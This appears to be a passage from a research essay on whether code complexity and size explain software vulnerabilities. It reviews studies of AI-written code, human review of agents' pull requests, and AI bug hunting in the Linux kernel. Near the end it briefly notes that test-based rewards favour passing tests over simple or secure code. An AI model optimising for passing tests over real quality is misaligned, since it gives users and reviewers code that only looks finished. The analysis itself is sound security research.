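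The tool in *LEOPARD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2019) sorts a program's functions into groups with equal complexity, which it calculates from cyclomatic complexity and the number and nesting of loops. It then ranks the functions within each group by 11 other measures, such as how many parameters they take, how much they manipulate pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and how many `if` statements lack an `else`. Finally, it flags the top function in every group, then the next in every group, until it reaches the number the user wants.

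Flagging 20% of functions this way caught 74% of the vulnerable ones in 11 C and C++ projects. Du and colleagues chose this design because ranking functions by complexity alone would miss simple vulnerable functions, such as the original two-line `can_read`. The tool also helped them find 22 new bugs, eight of them vulnerabilities.

LEOPARD's success suggests that predicting vulnerabilities depends on what code does as well as how many paths it has, since pointer errors cause many vulnerabilities in C. But size could still explain some of that success, because the longer of two equally complex functions will usually have more pointers.

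Zimmermann and colleagues found another sign that a program's purpose matters. When they predicted which Vista binaries were vulnerable from the names of the other binaries each one used, median recall doubled to 40%, with a precision of 60%. They suggest that these dependencies indicate a binary's purpose. For example, binaries that connect to the internet share certain dependencies and face more attacks.

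A recent large test shows how little information the measures contain. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, used PrimeVul, a collection of 224,533 C and C++ functions from 755 open-source projects, of which 6,062 were vulnerable. They trained a classifier on 23 simple measures, including cyclomatic complexity, loop nesting and pointer use, and tested it on later code. They scored it by

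F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which is high only if both precision and recall are high. The classifier scored 20.3 out of 100. Random guessing scored 4.4, and the best of five language models trained for the task scored 20.7. A classifier that used just one of the 23 measures got more than 90% of the language models' performance.

A score of 20 could mean, for example, that a classifier finds a fifth of the vulnerable functions and that a fifth of its warnings are right. Simple measures therefore carry some information about vulnerabilities in a broad range of projects, but most of them seem to give the same information. Weissberg and colleagues did not separate complexity from size in this comparison, and one of their measures, the number of nodes in a function's syntax tree, is close to a measure of the function's length. The language models they tested were small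 or are now old, so their tie with the classifier is weak evidence of how today's models would perform.

### Known vulnerabilities are a biased sample

All of these studies count only the vulnerabilities that people have found, and that number depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose a popular network component and an obscure settings page each contain ten vulnerabilities, and researchers find five in the component and one in the settings page. If the component is also more complex, complexity will appear to multiply vulnerabilities by five even though it has no effect.

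Blessing and colleagues measured part of this bias by comparing OpenSSL with its reduced versions, LibreSSL and BoringSSL. From 2010 to 2020, the public list of vulnerabilities had 153 entries for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. Yet most of the 59 older OpenSSL flaws they checked by hand were also present in each of the other two. The official counts for LibreSSL and BoringSSL were therefore far too low, and comparing the libraries by those counts would greatly overestimate the benefit of simpler code.

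People also examine code more closely at some times than at others. The OpenSSL release that introduced Heartbleed had the highest rate of vulnerabilities, and the discovery of that flaw led many people to examine the code. New code also looks safer than old code because vulnerabilities are discovered slowly. In three encryption libraries, half of the vulnerabilities remained open to attack for more than four years before a fix came out. Some vendors also seem to report mainly their most serious flaws. Android's listed vulnerabilities had a median severity of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 5.0 for the encryption libraries.

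The bias could also hide a real effect of complexity. If complicated code makes flaws harder to spot, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, more of its flaws will be missing from the records, and the true link between complexity and flaws will be stronger than the measured one. Counts of known flaws can't show which bias is larger.

Undiscovered flaws also affect the measured accuracy of predictions. If reviewers later found vulnerabilities in 200 of the 2,425 false alarms in the example above, precision would rise from 9% to about 17%.

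### If size does most of the work

If length explains most of the link between complexity and vulnerabilities, two 1,000-line programs would be about equally risky even if one had twice as many branches, and a 2,000-line program that did the same job would be about twice as risky. Splitting a long function into pieces would improve its complexity score without changing the risk. Removing duplicated code or an unused feature would still help, as it did in the debloating experiments, so unnecessary code is a risk whether length or complexity explains the link.

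Adjusting for size can also hide part of the harm, because branches take up lines. Compared with Fix A, Fix B adds 16 lines and 6 points of cyclomatic complexity to `can_read`, and its cache and fallback necessarily make the function longer. An analysis that holds length constant compares Fix B with other 20-line functions, but the programmer was choosing between Fix B and the 4-line version in Fix A.

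The size confound is a strong objection to the claim that branching itself makes code insecure, but a weak objection to the claim that surplus code does. Separating the effects of branching and code size would take an experiment in which programmers built the same features at the same length with different amounts of branching, and attackers then searched each version equally hard. The studies of Firefox, Windows and Linux used existing code, in which the files that handled the most difficult tasks may have been long, complex and also attractive to attackers.

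## Whether complexity explains the vulnerabilities in AI-written code

AI-written code contains many vulnerabilities, but researchers have seldom checked whether complexity caused them. In the most direct test, vulnerabilities increased with complexity. But in the most detailed audit of real applications, over half of the flaws broke security rules that nobody had stated, which even very simple code can do.

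### Ten rounds of "improvement"

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), Shukla, Joshi and Syed started with ten samples of C and Java code for security-critical jobs, such as hashing passwords and building database queries. They used static analysis tools and expert review to check that the samples had no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to improve each sample ten times in a row, with no human edits between rounds. They did this with each of four kinds of prompt, which gave 40 sequences and 400 new versions.

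| The prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities | Critical vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Faster or leaner code | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

According to the abstract, critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The correlation between increases in complexity and the number of vulnerabilities was 0.64. On average, a 10% rise in complexity went with 14.3% more vulnerabilities.

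The security prompts led to the fewest vulnerabilities, but they also produced the clearest examples of complexity making code less secure. GPT-4o often added unnecessary layers of encryption or validation, which Shukla and colleagues call overengineering, and subtle flaws appeared where the layers met. The model also replaced standard library functions with its own versions, and 8 of the 38 vulnerabilities were errors in cryptography. Only 27% of the rounds with security prompts made the code more secure overall.

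Prompts for new features had a similar effect on a function that checked login tokens. In the first round, the model added a cache that could leak information through response times. Later rounds added stored data that attackers might manipulate, a password-recovery feature that disclosed information, and finally a multi-factor login with faulty fallbacks.

### What the correlation leaves open

The paper doesn't show how the 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities was calculated. The original samples had no known vulnerabilities, and a rise from zero can't be expressed as a percentage, so the baseline must be a later version. The average number of vulnerabilities of any severity rose 124%, from 2.1 per version in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7. Either critical vulnerabilities grew much more slowly than the rest, or the two figures measure different things.

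The four totals in the table add up to 387, which also looks too low. Each round produced 40 versions, so the published averages (2.1, then 4.7, then 6.2 in the last three rounds) imply about 1,850 vulnerabilities across all versions. The totals and averages are consistent if the researchers counted each flaw once, however many rounds it lasted. The average flaw would then have lasted almost five rounds.

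The regression of vulnerabilities on complexity treats the 400 versions as separate observations, but most versions inherited flaws from the one before. The versions belong to 40 sequences that grew out of ten programs, so the link between complexity and vulnerabilities is less certain than it appears from the published statistics.

The regression adjusts for the type of prompt and the round, but not for lines of code, so the size confound applies here too. Many of the prompts also asked for new features. A second way to log in, for example, needs more code and enlarges the attack surface, however simple the code is.

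In two of the paper's three detailed examples, GPT-4o also made the code less secure by removing a protection early on. When asked for faster code, it removed a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing outside a block of memory. When asked for general improvement, it simplified how a program built database queries and dropped the mechanism that kept users' text separate from database commands.

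### A similar test with more programs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs, with the same four kinds of prompt and ten rounds each. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the 96 sequences had more Semgrep findings at the end than at the start.

| The prompt asked for | Average lines changed | Sequences that got worse | Correlation between lines changed and getting worse |
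|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 79.6 | 52.8% | 0.16 |
| General improvement | 60.5 | 44.5% | 0.12 |
| Faster code | 40.6 | 38.2% | 0.09 |
| Better security | 36.4 | 28.6% | 0.07 |

The percentages are approximate at best. Each kind of prompt should have had the same number of sequences, so the percentages should average 43.7%, but they average 41.0%.

Prompts that led to more rewriting also made more sequences worse. But among sequences with the same kind of prompt, the amount of rewriting was barely correlated with the outcome. The kind of prompt therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of rewriting. Chen, Bian and colleagues measured complexity only in the starting programs, so their results don't show whether the code that became less secure also became more complex.

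The researchers also tested three other models, counting only critical and high-severity findings. The number of these findings rose in 10.5% of sequences with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. These percentages aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 43.7%, which includes findings of every severity. With Claude and DeepSeek, the average number of critical and high-severity findings fell slightly over the ten rounds.

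The experiment also shows that simplifying code can make it less safe. When asked to "simplify the code", a model deleted a function that validated users' input. This removed a layer of protection, but two static analysis tools gave no new warnings because the program still had another defence against malicious database commands.

To find losses like this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 review GPT-5-Nano's code under several safeguards.

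| Safeguard | Lines changed, compared with no safeguard | Sequences with more hidden security problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.5% |
| Reject changes that fail tests | −43% | 22.9% |
| Reject changes that fail tests or add static analysis warnings | −45% | 12.5% |
| The researchers' system | −19% | 2.1% |

The researchers' system also uses tests and static analysis, limits the size of each change, and blocks the removal of code it has identified as a security check. Changing far fewer lines didn't reduce the hidden problems, but the system that protected existing checks nearly eliminated them. The reviewer was a language model and may have made mistakes, but it judged all the methods in the same way.

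### Security findings in real repositories

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran static analysis before and after each commit and counted the new issues on changed lines. Of the 484,366 issues they found, 22,687 concerned security, and these came from 1.7% of the commits. They report that 22.7% of all tracked issues remained in the latest versions of the repositories, but don't give a separate figure for security issues.

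The assistants fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced. (A code smell is a sign that code may be hard to maintain, such as an unused variable.) But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. If untidy code were the main cause of insecure code, security issues would probably have fallen too. However, code smells are only a rough substitute for complexity, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure complexity directly or compare the commits with human ones.

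The most common security issue, at 38% of the total, was building a file path in a way that might let an attacker reach other folders. Unsafe format strings made up another 21%, and either mistake can be made in a single line of code.

Comparisons with human code give mixed results. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) reports that agents' contributions had 1.14 times as many security findings per line as human ones, and 1.51 times as many serious findings. Because these are rates per line, the amount of code can't explain the difference. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that vibe-coded commits, which agents write almost entirely, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits.

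Kraishan, by contrast, found hard-coded passwords or keys in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of humans'. No type of vulnerability was significantly more common in the agents' pull requests. None of these three comparisons links the security findings to complexity.

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) found at least one security weakness in 38.9% of 4,022 pull requests by AI agents. Of these weaknesses, 82.3% concerned the supply chain, meaning the outside code and services that a project relies on. Nearly all the critical weaknesses were hard-coded passwords or keys, and human collaborators had introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaks. The paper doesn't report results on complexity, but a single line of code is enough to leak a password.

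### A study that measured both

In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) measured complexity and security findings for 4,762 pull requests that had drawn no comments. The pull requests were to Python projects, and almost all came from OpenAI's Codex. The project's total cyclomatic complexity rose in 36.9% of the pull requests and fell in 3.2%, while the number of Semgrep security findings stayed the same in 98.5%.

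About 1,756 pull requests therefore raised complexity, while only about 70 changed the number of security findings. Even if all 70 raised both complexity and the number of findings, about 96% of the pull requests that raised complexity did not increase the number of findings.

This is weaker evidence against complexity as the explanation than it looks. Total complexity goes up whenever someone adds a function, however simple. At OpenSSL's rate of 1.2 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, a 50-line pull request would contain 0.06 on average, so most would contain none whether or not complexity causes them. Semgrep searches for known patterns, so it would probably not detect a flaw like the missing suspension check in `can_read`.

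### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The list covers May 2025 to 24 March 2026. According to the site, the researchers start with the commit that fixed a vulnerability and use the project's history to find the commit that caused it. They then look for an AI tool's signature on that commit, and a language model checks whether the commit introduced the flaw.

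The monthly count of vulnerabilities in AI-written code rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. An increase in the amount of AI-written code would produce a rise like this even if the code's quality stayed the same.

The true number is probably much higher, because many projects remove the signatures. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, cited OpenClaw, which seems to be largely AI-written but has clear signs of AI in only about 20 of its more than 300 security advisories. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao estimated that the real total was 5 to 10 times the number detected. The public list gives each vulnerability's severity, AI tool and programming language, but not the complexity of the code.

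### Flaws in short tasks

AI models often write vulnerable code even when they start from scratch on a short task, which suggests that complexity built up over many changes is not the main cause of the vulnerabilities. Veracode tests models on short coding tasks that they can complete securely or insecurely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a report by Veracode's Jens Wessling, in which 45% of the samples failed the security tests and newer and larger models did no better.

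Veracode sells security tools, so it benefits when people worry about insecure code. But Shukla and colleagues cite an earlier academic test with a similar result, in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot had vulnerabilities. Both tests used tasks that invite security mistakes, so the failure rate in ordinary code is probably lower. Improta and colleagues also reported more security findings in AI-written Python and Java functions than in human-written ones, even though the human-written functions were about twice as long.

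Veracode's tests measure security, not complexity. They rule out complexity left over from earlier changes as a cause of the vulnerabilities, but not needless complexity within a single answer. Fix B is only 20 lines long, but its vulnerability comes from a fallback that nobody asked for.

### Security rules that nobody stated

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined individual flaws to look for their causes. In vibe coding, a user describes an application, an AI agent writes it, and people read little of the code. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and audited 200 that were live on the web. AI auditors reported possible vulnerabilities, and two researchers checked each one that passed an automatic screening.

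They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. They measured the applications' size but not their complexity.

| Lines of code | Applications | Vulnerabilities per application | Vulnerabilities per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.3 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.4 | 0.22 |

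The larger applications had fewer flaws per line than the smaller ones. If connections between parts caused most of the flaws, they should have had more, because larger applications have more possible connections. But the auditors may have missed more flaws in the larger applications, or those applications may have had more low-risk code, such as page layouts.

The researchers also read the code, comments and commit history behind each vulnerability to work out how it had arisen.

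| How the vulnerability arose | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 55.5% |
| The agent built something that was only safe enough for a demo | 14.7% |
| A security measure didn't reach all the code that needed it | 9.3% |
| A fix for a visible error weakened security | 8.4% |
| Security depended on a step left to the user | 6.1% |
| Temporary code stayed in the finished application | 4.2% |
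| The agent relied on invented technical details | 1.1% |
| The instructions themselves were insecure | 0.8% |

The unstated rules typically required code to check users' input and enforce access rules on the server. The original `can_read` broke such a rule by ignoring suspended accounts.

The row about measures that didn't reach all the code is the most clearly related to complexity. In one application, an agent required a key for newly added functions but left 11 older ones unprotected. `can_download` had the same problem after Fix A. Complexity may also have contributed to vulnerabilities in other rows, since a missing check is easier to overlook in tangled code. But mishandled errors, the family that includes Fix B's flaw, made up only 3.5% of the vulnerabilities.

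Deng, Fan and Meng then recreated the circumstances of 70 vulnerabilities and had agents do the same tasks again, with small changes to the prompt.

| Prompt | Flaw returned, all types | Flaw returned, unstated rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Short, plain request | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Plus "write well-structured code" | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Plus "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |

If poor structure caused most of these flaws, asking for well-structured code should have helped more. The researchers didn't measure whether the code was better structured, so the comparison isn't conclusive. It does show that a few words about the software's purpose can prevent many vulnerabilities.

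In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The added requirements reduced the average number of findings per application from about 20 to about 13.5. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

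The same paragraph of security requirements also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications used, and serious findings in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the packages were unnecessary. In 38 pairs of applications with no users or accounts, 36 of the versions with security requirements included a login or session package, compared with 17 of the plain versions. Shukla and colleagues saw similar overengineering with much older models.

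Stating the rules therefore made the agents' own code safer, while the extra components introduced flaws from outside that code. Andročec graded the complexity of the tasks but not of the code. The average number of findings rose from 14.1 for the simplest tasks to 20.2 for the most complex, which could be due to more code, more features or harder security decisions.

### Copied flaws and missing information

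Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

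Complexity probably doesn't explain this gap. In the paper's main example, the secure code is slightly more complex than the insecure code because it has one more check. Sun and colleagues didn't measure complexity, but they kept the task and the rest of the project the same.

When researchers asked agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so complexity didn't hide most of the copied flaws from them. Duplication could still make the problem worse, because each copy of a flaw gives an agent another example to follow.

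Insecure code in a model's training data might have a similar effect. Models learn from public code, much of which is old or insecure, and GPT-4o sometimes used outdated encryption methods in the experiment by Shukla and colleagues. None of these experiments compared otherwise identical models trained with and without the insecure examples, which would be necessary to show that training data caused this.

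An agent may also lack information about how people will run the software. In one vibe-coded application, the agent saved database backups in the project folder and left it to the user to keep them private. The user then published the folder on GitHub, exposing customers' email addresses and scrambled passwords. The backup code could have been simple and still led to this leak.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

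A better test would vary complexity, size and security instructions independently. Researchers could start with working programs that have no known vulnerabilities and write three versions of each:

- a short, simple version;
- a version with the same simple core plus harmless code for unrelated features;
- a version as long as the padded one, but with the core logic tangled across many branches and functions.

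All three versions would have to pass the same functional and security tests. Agents would then add the same feature to each version, with or without a list of security rules. As Andročec suggests, the runs without rules should get an unrelated paragraph as long as the rules, in case prompt length itself affects the results. The researchers would attack the finished programs, as Sun and colleagues did, because static analysis can miss deleted checks.

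The results might look like this, with invented numbers for the share of insecure programs:

| Starting code | No security rules | Security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | 24% | 8% |
| Long and simple | 30% | 12% |
| Long and tangled | 36% | 18% |

Comparing the bottom two rows isolates the effect of tangled code, which is 6 percentage points in both columns. Comparing the top two isolates the effect of length, which averages 5 points. Stating the rules lowers the share by 16 to 18 points. In this example, complexity causes vulnerabilities, but missing instructions cause many more.

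A study would need about 800 independent runs for each of the two long versions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6 points. Repeating a few tasks many times wouldn't be enough, because runs of the same task tend to go wrong in the same way. Deng, Fan and Meng carried out 1,680 runs in their replay experiment, so a study of this size is feasible, but they used only 70 tasks.

This design tests how existing complexity affects an agent's next change. To test the effect of complexity that agents create themselves, researchers could have agents extend the same programs over many rounds. In half of the runs, someone would simplify the code after each round while keeping every feature and security check. If accumulated complexity causes vulnerabilities, the simplified programs should end up with fewer.

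## Whether human reviewers and AI bug finders can keep up

Many arguments for simple code assume that people will have to read it. Saltzer and Schroeder, for example, wanted protection code to be small because somebody had to inspect it line by line. Complexity might matter less if AI can inspect the code instead. In 2026, AI systems found thousands of flaws in large, complicated programs, but people still had to judge many of the reports and get the fixes to users, and attackers also had AI.

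### Two views of AI inspection

The optimistic view is that human reviewers have limited time, while having a model read code costs little. A company can have a model search every file in a program for vulnerabilities and repeat the search after every change. Copied checks like the one in `can_download` are dangerous because a maintainer may forget a copy, but an automatic search can look for all of them. OpenAI's *Patch the planet* describes a programme for securing open-source software that includes a search of this kind, which takes published vulnerabilities and looks for similar ones in other code. On this view, a team could let agents write complicated code and spend some of the time saved on scanning it.

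Critics can still object that a scan finds only some of the flaws and that surplus code gives it more to search. A model also can't always infer from the code which rules the owner wanted. Over half of the flaws that Deng, Fan and Meng found in vibe-coded applications broke rules that nobody had stated. The original `can_read` looks fine to a reader who doesn't know that the service suspends accounts. A good bug finder might notice `is_suspended` elsewhere in the project and guess that `can_read` should check it, but somebody would still have to say whether the guess was right.

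### Large changes and human reviewers

Changes that introduce vulnerabilities tend to be large. In *When a Patch Goes Bad*, Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the widely used Apache HTTP Server to the 124 commits that introduced them. On average, these commits changed more than twice as much code as other commits, even after an adjustment for lines of code. A commit was also twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability if its author was new to the source code. That might be relevant to coding agents, which start each session without the earlier conversation, but the study long predates them.

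The study doesn't show that reviewers are worse at checking large commits. Large commits tend to contain more flaws before review, so reviewers could catch the same share of flaws in every commit and still miss more in the large ones.

Adding reviewers doesn't reliably make code more secure. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* examined 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to have vulnerabilities after release, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Risky files probably attract more reviewers, so the extra reviewers may not have caused the vulnerabilities. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had worked on security fixes before, which suggests that reviewers' security experience matters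 more than how many of them there are.

Agents also increase the amount of code to review. Suppose a team introduces 10 flaws a month and its reviewers catch 60% of them, so 4 get through. If an agent triples the code without changing the rate of flaws, the team introduces 30 and 12 get through. To get back to 4, the reviewers would have to catch 87% of the flaws while reading three times as much code. Over-editing makes this harder, because reviewers have to read the unnecessary changes too.

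### How agents' security changes fare in review

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, mostly from 2025, by five agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They identified 1,293 that were meant to improve security, for example by fixing a vulnerability or adding a login check. The table shows the share of closed pull requests that maintainers merged.

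| Pull requests | Security | Other | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| By humans | 79.2% | 83.5% | 4.3 |
| By agents | 61.5% | 77.3% | 15.8 |
| By agents, description under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% | −1.8 |
| By agents, 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% | −2.2 |
| By agents, over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% | 6.8 |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially wary of agents' security changes, but they also show that pull request size explains most of the 15.8-point gap. Three-quarters of the agents' security pull requests had long descriptions, and maintainers often rejected pull requests with long descriptions regardless of topic. The researchers used description length as a proxy for size because the dataset lacks line counts for many pull requests.

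The mix of agents explains the gap about equally well. OpenAI's Codex made 65% of all the pull requests but only about 22% of the security ones, and maintainers merged about 86% of its pull requests in both the security and non-security groups. If the five agents had made the non-security pull requests in the same proportions as the security ones, maintainers would have merged about 64% of the non-security ones, and the gap would be 3 or 4 points, much like the gap for humans. Codex also writes short descriptions, so the data can't show whether maintainers were responding to the size of a change or to the agent that wrote it.

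Reviews of agents' work were often quick. Half of the agents' security pull requests closed within 3.9 hours, compared with 7 hours for human ones. Half of the agents' other pull requests closed within 7 minutes, which is too short to review much code, though the developer who ran the agent may have read it before opening the pull request.

A reviewer can merge a pull request without finding every problem in it. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, filtered the same collection differently, which left 675 security-related pull requests. They ran Semgrep on the code before and after each change. According to their breakdown, 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14%) added at least one security finding, as did 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). If reviewers were filtering out the kinds of flaw that Semgrep detects, the share should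 have been clearly higher among the rejected pull requests.

Rabbi and colleagues also looked for factors that predicted whether maintainers would merge a pull request. The number of lines added made no significant difference after they controlled for factors such as the project's habits and the contributor's record. Projects with more open pull requests were less likely to merge a new one, which is consistent with reviewers being short of time.

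### What AI found in large codebases

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from the Linux kernel, which is enormous and has had decades of expert review. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system of AI agents that searched the kernel for flaws, tested whether they were real and wrote patches. In one run, the system confirmed and generated patches for 948 flaws that could let a user with limited access take full control of a computer. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per confirmed flaw. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), the system identified 1,724 flaws in all and exploited 948 of them in tests.

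Other searches have found flaws that people had missed for many years. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) recounts a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, who used the company's coding agent to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. He had never found one of that kind before.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell these models and benefit from impressive results, but the kernel's maintainers are clearly receiving reports of real flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October.

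Complexity therefore doesn't stop AI from finding flaws. The same results support the critics, since a large, complicated program still had about a thousand serious flaws after extensive human review.

### How many flaws do the searches miss?

Totals like these don't show how many flaws remain, or whether AI misses more of them in tangled code. The overlap between searches offers a clue to how many remain. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws in OpenAI's results. Biologists use overlap to estimate fish populations. If a third of the fish in a second catch carry tags from the first, the first catch probably took about a third of the fish in the lake. By the same reasoning, everyone else had found about a third of the kernel flaws of this kind before OpenAI published.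 The true share is probably lower, because different searches tend to find the same easy flaws.

An older experiment shows how repetition can make up for a weak detector. Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes finding an unknown kernel flaw with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, without giving it any tools. In a test on a flaw that Heelan already knew about, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs and reported something false in 28. If runs are independent and each has a chance p of finding the flaw, then

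chance of finding it in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, 20 runs have an 81% chance of finding it and produce about 6 false reports. If the surrounding code were so tangled that the chance per run fell to 1%, reaching 81% would take about 165 runs, which would produce about 46 false reports at the same false-alarm rate.

The 1% figure is invented, and current models are far better than o3. But the example suggests that complexity makes an AI search more expensive and produces more reports for somebody to check, though money and better models can compensate. OpenAI's programme for open-source projects automatically filters out duplicates and likely false alarms, then passes the strongest reports to security engineers, who confirm them by hand.

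### Finding flaws is easier than dealing with them

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. According to his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February 2026, after a flood of AI-written reports about problems that didn't exist. Later that year, the reports became accurate but even more of a burden. Each takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

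Stenberg says AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". Many reports describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability. The reports rarely include a fix, but fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. It takes longer to work out whether an attacker could use the bug, which depends on how the surrounding code behaves and is harder to judge when that code is complex. The project runs AI code analysers and still checks its code for complexity.

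The kernel's maintainers have had similar trouble. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), security reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the mailing list for them "almost entirely unmanageable". The maintainers responded partly by deleting old drivers and the code for ISDN, an outdated telephone technology, evidently because they thought unneeded code was still a burden to keep, even with AI.

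AI can also help with repairs. OpenAI's system wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws, and the company says maintainers are moving quickly. But users are not protected until they install the patches. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, switched to a two-week cycle for its stable updates, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) describe the strain on the companies that install patches. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that one Anthropic model had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week, which suggests that hurried patches were breaking systems. If so, coupling within those systems may have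 worsened the outages.

The rise in disclosures isn't bad news in itself, because most of these flaws probably existed before anyone reported them, and developers can't fix flaws they don't know about.

### Attackers use AI too

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), is about software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. Security testers originally used such software to check their own defences. The agents are faster and more thorough than human attackers working without it, and they are cheap to run in large numbers.

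*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC saying that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that "nearly everything" it had seen was preventable with good security practice. Its examples of what AI can now find in minutes are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, both of which can occur in simple code. An organisation that hasn't dealt with such basics probably has more urgent work than simplifying its functions.

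The NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, so its evidence would under-represent attacks that quietly exploit subtle flaws. It says that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect. Good practice also includes installing patches promptly, which becomes harder as their number grows. A large, tangled system probably has more places where someone could leave a key by mistake.

David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the reasoning. An attack either works or fails, and automated tools do well with such a clear measure of success, which defence often lacks. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person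 has to weigh each defensive action.

Test-based rewards have a similar imbalance, since it is easier to check automatically whether code passes its tests than whether it is simple or secure.

### One flaw against all of them

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. The formula for repeated searches also applies here, with n as the number of remaining flaws and p as the attacker's chance of finding each one. Suppose the developers of two programs scan their code and fix 90% of the flaws.

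| Flaws before the scan | Flaws left | Attacker succeeds if p is 10% | Attacker succeeds if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 200 | 20 | 88% | 18% |

If p is 10%, fixing 90 of the 100 flaws in the first program still leaves an attacker with a 65% chance of finding a way in.

Defenders can reply that they search first. If attackers use similar tools, they will mostly rediscover flaws that the developers have already fixed, and their chance of finding each remaining flaw will be closer to 1% than to 10%. Stenberg's experience supports this, because people running the same tools on curl often report the same flaw. But two-thirds of the kernel flaws that OpenAI found were apparently not under public discussion, so different searches can still find different flaws.

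Extra flaws raise the risk in both columns of the table. If surplus code adds flaws, it makes a program less secure even when the defender scans first and has tools at least as good as the attacker's.

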